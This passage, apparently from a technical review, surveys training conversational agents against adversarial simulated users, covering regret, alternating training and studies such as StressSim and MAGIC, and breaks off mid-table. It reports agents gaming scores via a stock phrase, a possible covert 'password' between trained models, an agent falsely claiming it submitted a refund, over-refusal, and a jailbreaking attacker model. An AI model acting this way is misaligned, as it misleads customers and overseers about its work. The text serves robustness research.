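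A shop that can guarantee solvable tasks may not need regret. If the best achievable score is the same number M for every user in the set, a policy's largest regret is M minus its lowest score, so ranking policies by largest regret gives the same order as ranking them by lowest score. Goal preservation moves the set towards that condition by removing customers like u4. Regret remains useful where some customers are inherently harder to serve well than others.

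### When the revealing users are rare

Regret is also directly relevant to loopholes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it usually coincides with the right one. In its example, a mouse searches a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner earns almost as much reward in training as one that learns to go to the cheese, but it fails when the cheese moves. A policy that relies on the stock phrase has much the same problem, since only certain customers expose its flaw.

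Training for a high average score can leave a policy pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training situations that expose the wrong goal. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing in the rest, so its average is at most α below the best. Real training stops near the best average, not exactly on it. If it stops within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, the wrong goal can survive. For example, if customers who expose the wrong goal appear in 1% of conversations and training ends within two percentage points of the optimum, failing completely with those customers lowers the average by at most one percentage point, which is small enough to go unnoticed.

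Training to minimize worst-case regret does not dilute the failure in this way, because the adversary can choose the situation that exposes it every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible score on any mix of the situations in the set, even one where the exposing situations are common. The proof assumes that the policy can see which situation it is in. A shop agent has to infer what kind of customer it has, so some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound loosens by that amount.

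They tested the idea in three small grid worlds and varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. When trained on random mazes, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of them. Every regret-based method they tried learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The adversaries stored and replayed the mazes with the highest estimated regret, and the more advanced ones also made small edits to produce variants. An adversary could not amplify a kind of maze that it never encountered and could not produce by editing. Similarly, the search has to be able to reach the user who exposes trick B.

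### The flaw in regret

The harder problem is that regret depends on the best achievable score, and a loophole can inflate it. Take honest help, trick A and policy C, with the three original customers. The best scores are 15 with u1, 9 with u2 and 5 with u3, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | u1 | u2 | u3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 9 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Trick A | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
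| Policy C | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Honest help comes last, and trick A ties with C for first place. The 15 that A earned by exploiting u1 counts as a score that a good policy should reach, so honest help has a regret of 9 for failing to exploit u1 as well. The result is no better if the developer can choose between policies at random. The smallest worst-case regret is then 3, which the developer gets by using trick A in half of all conversations and C in the other half.

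PAIRED would make this worse in practice. An antagonist that trained with u1 would discover the stock phrase, because that is how to score well with u1. The adversary would then get more reward from playing u1 than any other user, so it would keep presenting the protagonist with the one customer who rewards the trick. Unlike a maze, a user also reacts to what the agent says. Because PAIRED rewards the adversary and the antagonist for the same thing, they could in principle develop a password, with the customer cooperating only after hearing a phrase that the antagonist happens to use.

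The fault lies in the score, not in regret itself. Suppose a check showed that the stock phrase was worth only 3 with a real customer of u1's type, as it is with u2. The largest regrets would become 3 for honest help, 6 for trick A and 1 for policy C. Minimizing the largest regret would then rule out the trick and select policy C, the honest improvement that the worst-case standard had rejected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that they need a reliable reward in the situations that expose the wrong goal, and that real reward functions may be misspecified in those corner cases. Even with a sound reward, the maximum achievable reward is difficult to estimate. In their most complex grid world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, an adversary that estimated it from the best result so far was misled, and training on random mazes did better. Adversaries given the exact maximum,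 which a graph algorithm computed for each maze, did not have this problem, but no such algorithm exists for open-ended conversation.

The worst-case and regret standards are therefore sensitive to opposite errors. A score that is too high with one user doesn't help a policy that scores lower with another, so the 15 doesn't affect the worst-case standard. A user with whom every policy scores too low distorts the worst case but doesn't change regret.

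### Who keeps the score

So far, J(π, u) has been a fact about the conversation, such as whether the order in the database is correct. Many training set-ups instead ask the simulated user how satisfied it is, which already invites the approval-seeking that *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* describes. An adversarial user makes this problem worse because the agent's opponent then sets the score.

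In the plain worst-case game, the adversary's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. If the policy's reward is the user's rating, the adversary doesn't need to be difficult to deal with. It can chat pleasantly, receive the right tickets and still give one star. Because one star is the lowest rating available, training will push the adversary towards giving it every time. A user who rates everything the same is equivalent to u4, and the policy learns nothing from such a user because nothing it does changes its score.

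Rewarding the adversary for regret only partly fixes this. If it gives everyone one star, regret is zero and it gains nothing. But it can still increase regret by giving five stars to the antagonist's writing style and one star to the protagonist's, even when their service is identical. The protagonist would then learn to imitate a style that no real customer asked for.

The score therefore has to come from outside the user. Pinto and colleagues' setup already met this condition, because the physics simulator calculates the robot's reward and the opponent can change it only by pushing. For a shop agent, a program can compare the final database with the order assigned to the customer at the start. The adversary can then lower the score only through messages that make the order harder to understand or complete, which are the difficulties the policy should practise. Recommender agents are harder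 to score this way, because clicks and ratings are both the user's own behaviour and the usual measure of success. One option is to fix the user's tastes before the session begins and score each recommendation against them, whatever the user clicks.

Success in persuasion and emotional support cannot be checked against a database. Liu and colleagues use a frozen model to estimate how the adversarial user's mind changes, rather than having the user report it. The model estimates the user's beliefs, wishes and intentions, as well as how receptive, confident and positive the user is. The progress reward measures how far the user moves from its own starting point towards a fixed target for the task, so the user model gains nothing merely by starting further away. The agent never sees the frozen model's estimate. It receives a different one from a second model that reads only the dialogue, and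 it loses reward when the two estimates disagree. The researchers intend this as a safeguard against exploiting the estimator directly.

The safeguard reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the user model and the agent still write the text that the frozen estimator reads. A user model could learn phrases that the estimator wrongly scores as stubborn, and an agent could learn phrases that make an unmoved user look persuaded. Freezing the estimator keeps either side from shifting the scale during training, but it also means that any error they find won't be corrected. The game is also not strictly zero-sum, because the user model earns reward for rational replies too. That reward serves the same purpose as the plausible set U, but it penalizes implausible replies instead of forbidding them. If the penalty is too small, an adversary can still earn more reward overall by giving implausible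 replies.

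## How are the two models trained against each other?

Developers train the two models in turns, because the most damaging user depends on what the policy does, and the best policy depends on which users it meets. The procedure comes from Pinto and colleagues, who set it out for simulated robots in 2017. Liu and colleagues used the same cycle to train MASP, their pair of models for persuasion and emotional support.

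### The 2017 algorithm

Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning starts with two small neural networks that have random settings. The policy moves the robot's joints, and the adversary pushes the robot at points the researchers chose, such as its feet. At every time step both networks read the state, meaning the positions and speeds of the robot's parts, and act at the same moment. The physics simulator works out the result and gives the policy a reward r. The adversary gets −r. Training then runs as follows:

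1. Freeze the adversary. Let both networks act in many rollouts, and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Update the policy to earn more reward against these particular pushes. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a set number of times.
3. Freeze the policy, and record a new batch of rollouts.
4. Update the adversary so that the policy earns less. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new adversary, and continue until training settles.

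Freezing one model gives the other a stable problem to solve, which ordinary reinforcement learning assumes. An adversary that gets many updates per cycle can get too far ahead of the agent, while one that gets very few is nearly a fixed opponent. Pinto and colleagues used this alternating training as an approximation because an exact solution would require solving a game at every step, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of actions.

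They tested it on five simulated bodies: a pole balanced on a cart, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, and two runners with two legs each. For each, they trained 50 policies from different random starts and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary.

With no pushes in the test, the adversarially trained policies had a higher average reward on every body except the pole, where both methods did equally well. The gap between the best single policies was smaller. The best adversarially trained policy scored higher for the two runners (5,444 against 5,093, and 5,854 against 5,418) but slightly lower for the swimmer and the hopper. Part of the advantage in average reward therefore came from having fewer bad runs.

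The researchers ran two further tests. In one, they froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained policies performed better than the others, but this test was fairly easy for them because they had trained against similar pushes. In the other, the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground, which had stayed constant in training. The adversarially trained policies again performed better, so training against pushes had also prepared them for physical changes they had not encountered.

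The pushes also made sense to a human observer. When the pole was already tilting, the adversary pushed it further over. When the pole was upright on a moving cart, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to stay underneath.

All of these experiments used simulated robots. The comparison policies trained without any pushes, so the experiments do not show whether a learned adversary helps more than random pushes would. For user models, it is also unclear whether a trained adversary helps more than random omissions, which are much easier to produce.

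### From a push to a message

Each part of the algorithm has a counterpart in a conversation with a shop agent.

| Part | Simulated robot | Shop conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds of the robot's parts | Everything said so far, plus what the agent has looked up |
| Policy's action | Forces on the joints | The next message or change to the order |
| Disturbance | A push on the foot or body | A late, partial or confusing reply |
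| Limit on the adversary | A maximum force | The plausible set |
| Return | Total reward from the physics simulator | Whether the final database matches the order |

The limit on the adversary's force is the hardest part to adapt from robots to conversations. With the maximum force at zero, the robot's adversary has no effect and training is ordinary reinforcement learning, so researchers can raise the difficulty gradually from there. A conversation has no equivalent of zero force, because something must write the customer's messages even without an adversary. A developer could create a similar adjustable limit by starting with an ordinary simulated user and letting the adversary control only part of its behaviour, such as when it gives the order number.

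Feedback is also scarcer in conversations. The robot gets a reward at every step, which helps both networks learn which actions mattered, but a database check gives a single result for the whole conversation. The adversary has to learn from that result which of the customer's messages caused the failure.

### Why the training can fail

An adversary that is too strong leaves the policy with nothing to learn, as happened to Dennis and colleagues' hopping robot. The damage starts before the reward reaches zero. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, plotted the states of a simulated walker at 50,000 moments in its training. With an unrestrained adversary, the robot was low to the ground, badly tilted and barely moving in many of those states, so it got too little practice at walking. Similarly,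 a simulated customer who leaves after one message would give a shop agent too little practice at serving customers.

Training can also fail by cycling, even when neither side is too strong. In an invented example, an agent can either confirm every detail or act quickly. An impatient customer leaves if the agent asks too much, while a careless customer makes mistakes that only a confirmation would catch. The table shows how many of 20 orders the agent completes.

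| Agent's behaviour | Impatient customer | Careless customer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 4 | 16 |
| Acts quickly | 14 | 6 |

Suppose the agent starts by acting quickly. In its training phase, the adversary learns to play a careless user, and the agent's score falls to 6. The agent then learns to confirm everything, which raises its score to 16. The adversary switches to playing an impatient user, the score falls to 4, and the agent goes back to acting quickly. The agent's score rises by 10 in each of its own training phases, so the curve looks like steady learning, but after two rounds the agent has returned to its original strategy.

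Choosing between the two behaviours at random breaks the cycle. An agent that confirms in 40% of conversations and acts quickly in the rest completes 10 orders on average with either customer, so the adversary gains nothing by switching. A better agent would ask one question, watch how the customer reacts, and adapt. Suppose this agent completes 13 orders with the impatient customer and 15 with the careless one. Alternating training never favours it, because the agent meets only one kind of customer at a time, and the behaviour specialised for that kind completes one more order. Training with an equal mix of both customers does favour it, because adapting then averages 14 orders and each fixed behaviour averages 10.

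When the agent cycles in this example, it forgets how to handle careless customers as soon as they disappear from training. It can also forget without a full cycle, because nothing in the basic algorithm preserves a skill that the current adversary does not test. Developers can look for both faults by saving copies of the two models at intervals and testing every saved policy with every saved user. If training is making progress, later policies do at least as well with the old users as earlier ones did, whereas in a cycle, scores with an old user rise and fall. A simple countermeasure is to keep some old users in training.

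Alternating training is not guaranteed to converge. Reddi and colleagues report earlier findings that it can be unstable even in simple control problems where the robot's motion follows linear equations. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to the policy having to start adapting to a new adversary before it has finished adapting to the last one. As a result, training takes much longer and may never converge.

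A policy can also overfit to the one adversary it trained with. If the adversary finds one complaint that works and keeps using it, the policy learns to handle that complaint and little else. Policies can also adapt to training partners that are not adversarial. In an exploratory study, Bao and colleagues trained copies of their small shop agent with either a 20-billion-parameter or a 120-billion-parameter model as the customer. After four passes through the tasks, each copy outperformed the other with its own training partner, by 3.9 points with the smaller model and 8.8 with the larger. These were single training runs tested on 34 tasks, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

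### Remedies from robotics

In Reddi and colleagues' curriculum, from 2023, the adversary chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(−Q(s, a) / α),

where Q(s, a) is the return the policy can expect after that action and α is a temperature, which starts high and falls as the policy improves. Suppose the adversary has two options, one that leaves the policy with an expected score of 2 and one that leaves it with 6. At a temperature of 40, the adversary chooses the more damaging option 52% of the time. It does so 73% of the time at a temperature of 4, and 98% at a temperature of 1.

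This approach must be changed to work for users, because a customer who chose words at random would write nonsense, whereas a robot can be pushed at random. A developer could multiply the exponential by the probability that an ordinary simulated user would give the reply. At a high temperature, the adversary would then behave like the ordinary user. As the temperature fell, it would increasingly favour the most damaging replies that such a user might give.

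The 2025 remedy by Wu and colleagues concerns the critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The policy learns from these estimates, so it suffers when a change in the adversary makes them wrong. UACER trains several critics in parallel, starts them from different settings to keep them from making identical mistakes, and combines them as

estimate = average + β × standard deviation.

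The weight β starts at 1 and falls quickly towards zero. Early in training, disagreement among the critics raises an action's estimated value, so the policy tries the action and learns more about it. Later, the estimate depends almost entirely on the critics' average. The researchers prove that the combined estimate approaches the true value if each critic is right on average, which is a strong assumption when the adversary keeps changing. The proof does not show that the two models will converge.

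The same team's 2026 method, RACER, makes the adversary risk-sensitive. It defines a risk score R that grows as the robot gets closer to falling, for example when its body drops below a certain height. The adversary's reward becomes −(r + R), so it loses reward while the robot is in danger and learns to ease off. In the team's tests on the walking task, an adversary that pushed harder when the robot was already unstable severely disrupted training, whereas one that eased off led to higher and steadier rewards. RACER also penalises large differences between the estimates of the robot's two critics.

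In both papers, Wu and colleagues tested each finished policy by freezing it and training a new adversary against it. The table gives the average reward over five runs, with the reported spread, for the two tasks the papers share.

| Method | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Original alternation (2017) | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 268.1 ± 52.0 |
| Gradually more damaging adversary (2023) | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 292.9 ± 42.1 |
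| Several critics, UACER (2025) | 342.0 ± 8.5 | 312.6 ± 30.4 |
| Risk-sensitive adversary, RACER (2026) | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |

The 2023 method is about level with the original here, although Reddi and colleagues found it clearly better in their experiments. UACER has a large lead in walking and a small one in running. It did best on harder tasks that are not in the table. On a hopping task it scored 96.6, and no other method exceeded 15.3. On a task where the robot had to swing a pole upright and was rewarded only near success, UACER scored 334.8, while two other variants of adversarial training scored zero in every run.

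The evidence for RACER is weaker. On all four of its tasks, its lead over the best earlier adversarial method is smaller than the spread between its own runs. The 2026 paper does not compare RACER with UACER, which has a higher average than RACER on both tasks they share.

Some of the instability may not come from the adversary. For the 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues measured the average percentage drop in performance from one test to the next during training. On the hopping task, the drop was 27.9% for UACER, 30.2% for the original alternation, and 33.4% for a policy trained with no adversary. On the running task, however, the policy trained with no adversary was the steadiest, with a drop of 4.5% compared with 7.7% for UACER.

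Extra critics would help only some language-model agents, because some training methods, such as the GRPO that Bao and colleagues used, have no critic. Having the adversary ease off in dangerous states is easier to apply to these agents, at least in principle. A user model could lose reward for adding difficulties when the customer is already about to give up, so that the agent could practise recovering.

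### Two language models in turn

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) alternates training between two language models, an attacker that rewrites requests and a defender that answers them. The attacker plays a malicious user who wants harmful answers, but the training scheme would also suit an attacker that plays a difficult customer.

An off-the-shelf assistant usually refused to play the attacker, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of the role. They then used GRPO to train the attacker and defender in alternating phases. In the defender's phase, the frozen attacker writes one version of each request, the defender writes several answers to it, and training reinforces the better answers. In the attacker's phase, the attacker writes several versions of each request, the frozen defender answers each one once, and training reinforces the versions that harm the defender most.

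An earlier method trained a single model in both roles. Wen and colleagues argue that the opposite goals then pull the same parameters in opposite directions, which is why the two models here are separate.

Half of the 30,000 requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing them, because otherwise it could win by refusing everything. A shop agent trained only with the most difficult customers might develop a similar fault, such as demanding three confirmations from everyone, so its training should include ordinary customers too.

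Wen and colleagues also prove that the defender gives only safe answers once neither side can improve, provided that every request has a safe answer. This condition holds because the defender can always refuse. The proof does not carry over to a shop agent, because no reply always completes the order. The nearest equivalent is goal preservation, which at least keeps it possible to complete the order.

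### A user that adapts without opposing

In *EAU*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change the simulated user during training without making it an opponent. While a small policy model trains, a coding agent (Claude Code running Claude Opus 5) periodically reads the logs and transcripts and can then revise the simulated user, the rewards for partial progress and the training settings. The simulated user's replies come partly from a language model and partly from a rule-based program that the coding agent can edit.

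In ColBench, one of the tests, an agent writes a Python function from an incomplete description and can question a simulated colleague who has the reference solution. By the stricter of two measures, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 60.0% of tasks after this training, compared with 43.9% with InfoPO, the best earlier method, and 20.0% with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and no coding agent. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 53.3%, 42.6% and 24.0%. The gain was smaller on τ²-bench, where the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 21.5% across three kinds of customer service, compared with 18.5% for PPO and 18.0% for InfoPO. It did worse than InfoPO on the retail tasks.

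Most of the rise to 60.0% must have come from changes other than the mixed user, or from combining the changes. When Cai and colleagues varied only the user on ColBench, the policy succeeded in 20.0% of tasks after training with the language model, 17.7% with the rules and 21.3% with an equal mixture. The 1.3-point difference between the mixture and the language model is well within the spread between repeated tests. The whole process also took up to five training runs, and the researchers did not give the other methods the same total amount of computation.

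Records from two of the ColBench runs show how the coding agent adjusted the user, a simulated colleague. It let the colleague give three facts per reply instead of one, but reversed the change after finding that the colleague was disclosing the reference solution. It also had the colleague volunteer facts more often. One measure of success went up, but the policy's rate of asking questions fell from 40% to 26%, so the agent reversed that change too. Both are cases of the early-disclosure loophole, and the reward alone would not have revealed the second. The agent also traced a deadlock affecting 41% of conversations to a faulty counter.

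The researchers also blocked any change that would make training harder until the policy had succeeded in 80% of recent attempts. This resembles Reddi and colleagues' curriculum, but EAU does not reward the user for making the policy fail. The coding agent adjusts the user to provide useful practice, so the policy trains with a changing user but not with an optimised adversary.

### Training a population of users

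In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) do train the user models, and Cai and colleagues cite their work as a way to avoid overfitting to a fixed user. Yu and colleagues call the predictable replies that a policy learns to exploit "simulator collapse". They report that policies trained against such replies do poorly with other simulators and with real people.

They offer two remedies. Verbalized Sampling, which doesn't change the simulator's training, has the model list a range of possible replies with their probabilities. The program then draws one of them, so less common replies appear more often. Co-Training updates the policy together with a population of trainable simulators, so that no single simulator's habits dominate.

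The researchers tested Verbalized Sampling and Co-Training on persuading someone to donate to charity, τ²-bench and a cooperation benchmark called CooperBench. Compared with training on one simulator, Verbalized Sampling improved success with held-out users by up to 9%, and Co-Training by up to 14%. A study with real people found a similar gain, which is important evidence because two models that learn together could develop habits that work only with each other. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, an essay on simulated users, warns that practice with a partner not trained to be human-like teaches narrow forms of cooperation that fail with people.

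A frozen user can still be a good training partner if it behaves realistically. Across eight environments, agents trained with the frozen simulator from *MIMESIS* outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with all nine held-out simulated users. Because these users were simulated, the result is weaker evidence about real people than Yu and colleagues' human study.

A varied population gives the policy a reason to tell customers apart, as in the example of the impatient and careless customers, but it may not include the worst-case opponent, meaning the most difficult plausible customer. Yu and colleagues designed Co-Training to prevent overfitting to one simulator, not to find the user the policy handles worst.

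None of these studies trains a plausible worst-case user alongside an agent that has to complete a task such as changing an order. MASP comes closest, but its tasks are persuasion, support, empathy and haggling. Other researchers may have tried this. A direct test would be to train one shop agent against such an adversary and another against random difficulties, for the same number of conversations, and then compare how they perform with real customers.

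## How are adversarial users built for conversational agents?

Judging a dialogue agent by its worst opponent goes back at least to *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems* by Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019). They define an agent's robustness as its worst-case performance against any feasible opponent, which is the inner minimum of the worst-case objective. They had in mind malicious users who would manipulate a system for their own gain, but the definition applies equally well to difficult customers. Much of the later work has focused on which opponents count as feasible, because an opponent that can write anything soon stops resembling a person.

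### A negotiating opponent

Their test case was an agent that negotiates with another player over how to split a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each. The players chat for up to ten turns, then each records who gets what. If the two records conflict, both players score zero.

Cheng and colleagues froze the agent and trained an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. The opponent's reward was its own score minus the agent's, and it learned only from how each negotiation ended. They also guaranteed the opponent a deal by giving it whatever items the agent had not claimed.

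With an ordinary opponent of its own kind, the agent averaged 5.00 points and the opponent 5.05. With the trained opponent, the agent averaged 4.79 and the opponent 7.11. The agent's loss looks small because its 5.00 average includes zeros for the 24% of ordinary negotiations that ended in conflicting records, which could not happen with the trained opponent. In the ordinary negotiations that ended in a deal, the agent must have averaged about 6.5.

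The opponent's success came partly from garbled English. In one negotiation it wrote "take book you get rest", which seems to offer the agent the hats and the ball. The agent replied "deal" but then claimed only the book, so it got 2 points and the opponent got 9.

Other opponents had access to the agent's internal weights. One changed two words in an ordinary sentence to make the agent end the negotiation and record a division that was bad for it. For example, the sentence "i need the balls and fine book" left the agent with nothing. Against a version that also chose when to attack, the agent averaged 2.95 points and the opponent averaged 8.73.

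These are worst cases over a set of opponents with very few constraints. The researchers limited the edits to two words to keep the sentences readable, and they concede that the results are slightly unnatural. Little else in the method required the opponent to write like a person, so it mostly found faults in how a small neural network processed English, and a customer might never trigger them.

They then retrained the agent, alternating its updates with the opponent's as Pinto and colleagues had done with robots. The trained opponent's average lead of 2.32 points became a deficit of 1.80. It still came out ahead in 63% of negotiations, down from 69%, so its losses must have been large. Retraining helped less against opponents that were not used in it. The strongest weight-reading opponent's lead shrank from 5.78 points to 3.98, and the two-word editor's from 4.95 to 4.52.

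Retraining also improved the agent's results with the ordinary opponent. The two sides recorded the same division 92% of the time, up from 76%, and the agent's average score rose from 5.00 to 6.64. Some of this gain may have come simply from more training, because no comparison agent got the same amount of extra training with ordinary opponents. The study both trained an adversary and retrained the agent against it, but did almost nothing to keep the adversary plausible.

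### Customers made difficult by hand

To make simulated users realistically difficult, developers can start with customer behaviour that businesses already know. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on marketing research and logs of real chatbot conversations to identify four types of uncooperative customer.

| Customer | Behaviour | How the program produces it |
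|---|---|---|
| Unavailable service | Asks for something the agent cannot do, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat option | A language model adds three such requests to the assigned goal |
| Tangential | Chats about unrelated matters and complains if the agent ignores them | A language model writes remarks to suit a randomly chosen persona |
| Impatient | Urges, threatens or abuses the agent | An outburst becomes more likely each time the agent reports a failure or delays, and the customer stays sour afterwards |
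| Incomplete | Sends a few words or half a sentence | A language model shortens the message in the style of real users, or the program cuts it off at a random point |

A tracker records which parts of the request the customer has given the agent. If the program cuts a message short, the tracker marks the lost detail as unsent, and the customer has to give it again. If the customer tries to leave early, the tracker makes it provide the missing details. The agent therefore eventually gets all the information, though perhaps in a poor order.

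The researchers tested five agents, all built on models from 2024 and 2025. The tasks came from τ-bench and MultiWOZ, a collection of bookings for trains, taxis, hotels and restaurants. An agent succeeded only if the final database exactly matched the correct one. The table gives the percentage of MultiWOZ bookings that each agent completed, averaged over four attempts at 89 tasks.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Tangential | Impatient | Incomplete |
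|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |

Tangential customers reduced success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative customers across both benchmarks. Agents that tried to keep up with the chat failed more often to make any booking.

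The other customers caused different failures. When customers asked for an unavailable service, several agents kept looking up the same documentation. Qwen3-235B seldom did that, but it more often invented the results of database calls it had not made. Some agents wasted their turns apologising to impatient customers, and each delay could provoke another outburst. The researchers found that the limit of 30 reasoning steps per conversation was normally enough, but an agent that kept apologising or rereading documentation could run out.

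GPT-4.1-mini's performance fell only slightly with any single difficult behaviour but much more with certain pairs. On MultiWOZ it completed 76.1% of bookings for customers who were both tangential and incomplete, compared with 89.3% and 88.2% for customers with only one of those habits. When the researchers described the same pair of habits only in the simulated user's prompt, GPT-4.1-mini completed 87.6%, so prompting alone apparently produces customers who are easier to serve. Nine human judges also preferred the customers built with more than a prompt in about 70% of comparisons.

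Shim and colleagues then fine-tuned small agents on conversations with these customers, so their study includes the training half of the method. But they did not optimise the adversary, and every agent faces the same four behaviours, whether or not those are the ones it handles worst.

A related approach changes a simulated customer's character by adjusting the user model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a language model. A trait such as impatience corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these activations. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents TraitBasis, a method that finds such directions and pushes the activations along them as the user model writes. TraitBasis requires no fine-tuning or extra data, and researchers can combine traits and set the strength of each one.

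The strength setting for each trait works like the limit on a robot adversary's force. At zero strength, the model simulates its usual customer, and a developer could then raise impatience or incoherence in small steps. This requires access to the user model's activations, which providers of closed models seldom give.

He et al. used TraitBasis to extend τ-bench to τ-Trait, which covers airline, retail, telecom and telehealth tasks. Leading models' performance fell by 2% to 30% on average when the simulated customers became more impatient, incoherent or sceptical. The researchers chose the traits in advance and did not search for the combination that would most reduce a given agent's performance.

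### A search for the most damaging customer

Sharma and colleagues do search, with a system called StressSim, which rewrites the simulated user's instructions without changing any model's weights.

The simulated user has three parts, each of which uses GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. A goal tracker splits the assigned goal into sub-goals, such as finding an order and returning one item from it. During the conversation, it marks each sub-goal as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or spoiled by the user's own error. A planner reads the tracker's record and the conversation so far, then decides which details to give, what to ask, what tone to take, whether to make a deliberate mistake and whether to end the conversation. An utterance generator turns that plan into a message.

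The generator receives only the plan, not the full goal or the earlier conversation, so it cannot follow an assistant's tendency to give every detail at once. This removes one cause of the early-disclosure loophole, although the planner can still put too much in the plan.

The search changes only the planner's instructions, and it works like breeding:

1. Start with one set of instructions and have a language model write several variants.
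2. Run one conversation with each variant and score it.
3. Keep the best-scoring variants whose conversations were valid.
4. Show each survivor's record to a language model, including the sub-tasks that the agent failed, any broken validity rules and excerpts of the dialogue. The model writes new variants that might do more damage.
5. Test the new variants, merge them with the old ones and keep the best. Repeat for four rounds.

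The search uses 20 conversations in total for each task and starts over for every task and every agent. The instructions may contain tactics but no facts from the task, so the search has to find a way of behaving and cannot plant a misleading order number.

One successful set of instructions described a "slightly frazzled" traveller who is rushed, makes typing errors and asks for one missing detail at a time. The traveller booked a Cambridge restaurant for six people at noon on Sunday, then moved on to a train booking by asking "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" The agent took this for a change to the restaurant booking and moved the table to Monday at 17:00. The question was unclear because nobody had mentioned a train, so the agent should have asked what it meant.

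The customer's next message is harder to believe. The agent had just said the table was now booked for Monday, but the customer ignored this and asked about departures to London. Most people would have objected, and the agent might then have corrected its mistake.

An example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, reflects much worse on the agent. An anxious customer wanted to return a kettle and a keyboard but keep a pet bed. The agent identified the right order and items, said it had submitted the return, and quoted the refund, but it had never called the function that submits returns. The customer had no way of knowing this, and nothing in their behaviour excuses the agent's mistake.

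### The score and the validity rule

Each conversation gets a score, which the search tries to make as high as possible:

score = −(share of sub-tasks completed) − β × (1 − v).

A program checks the sub-tasks against the database. The number v is 1 if the conversation was valid and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the penalty for an invalid one. Sharma and colleagues set β to 5.

The share of completed sub-tasks lies between 0 and 1, so a valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, and an invalid one scores between −6 and −5. For example, a valid but harmless customer scores −1 if the agent completes every sub-task, while a customer who never gives the order number scores −5 if the agent completes none. Any β above 1 would rank every valid conversation above every invalid one.

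The guarantee applies to single conversations, but the formal objective is the average score over all the conversations that a set of instructions might produce. Instructions that sometimes break the rules can therefore score higher than instructions that never do. For example, instructions that always produce valid conversations and leave the agent completing 80% of sub-tasks average −0.8. Instructions that break the rules in one conversation out of ten but cut completion to 20% average −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7, which is higher. The actual search runs each variant only once, so it can also keep instructions that often produce invalid conversations if that one run is valid.

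The researchers also tried other penalties on MultiWOZ with Kimi K2.6 as the agent. The agent succeeded less reliably at a β of 2 than at a β of 10, but fewer conversations were valid on the first attempt (90% compared with 98%). The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between damage and validity. But with one conversation per variant, both penalties rank the variants in the same order because both exceed 1. The difference must therefore come from chance or from the score's effect on the language model that writes new variants.

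For a conversation to be valid, it must pass two kinds of check, both carried out by a language model acting as judge. One is information coverage: the user must state, confirm or agree to every detail the agent needs before the agent supplies it. The other has five parts, and the user must pass them all:

- They sound like a plausible customer.
- They don't contradict themselves.
- They don't deliberately block progress once things are clear.
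- They don't repeat themselves excessively.
- They are genuinely trying to get the assigned outcome.

Under the rule, one failed check can be enough to violate goal preservation. The rule also applies to the conversation as a whole, so it excludes a customer who denies having a receipt and then quotes from it. A user may still be confused, frustrated or slow to answer.

### Reliability over repeated conversations

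StressSim's main measure is pass^4, which estimates the chance that an agent would succeed four times out of four at the same task. Sharma and colleagues collect five valid conversations for each task, discarding invalid ones and trying again up to 15 times. If the agent succeeds in c of the five, then

pass^4 = (c choose 4) / (5 choose 4),

which is the share of possible groups of four conversations in which the agent succeeded every time. Five successes give 1, four give 0.2, and three or fewer give 0. The final figure is the average over all tasks.

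Pass^4 is a demanding standard. An agent that succeeds in each conversation with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, has an expected pass^4 of 0.66. At a probability of 0.8, it is 0.41, so a modest drop in success in single conversations can produce a much larger drop in pass^4. A business may still want this standard, since it can't leave an agent unsupervised if the agent processes a refund correctly on only four days out of five.

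The experiments covered 50 tasks from MultiWOZ and 50 each from the retail and airline parts of τ-bench. The table gives pass^4 with a standard simulated user, with the unavailable-service customer from Shim and colleagues, and with StressSim.

| Tasks | Agent | Standard user | Unavailable service | StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
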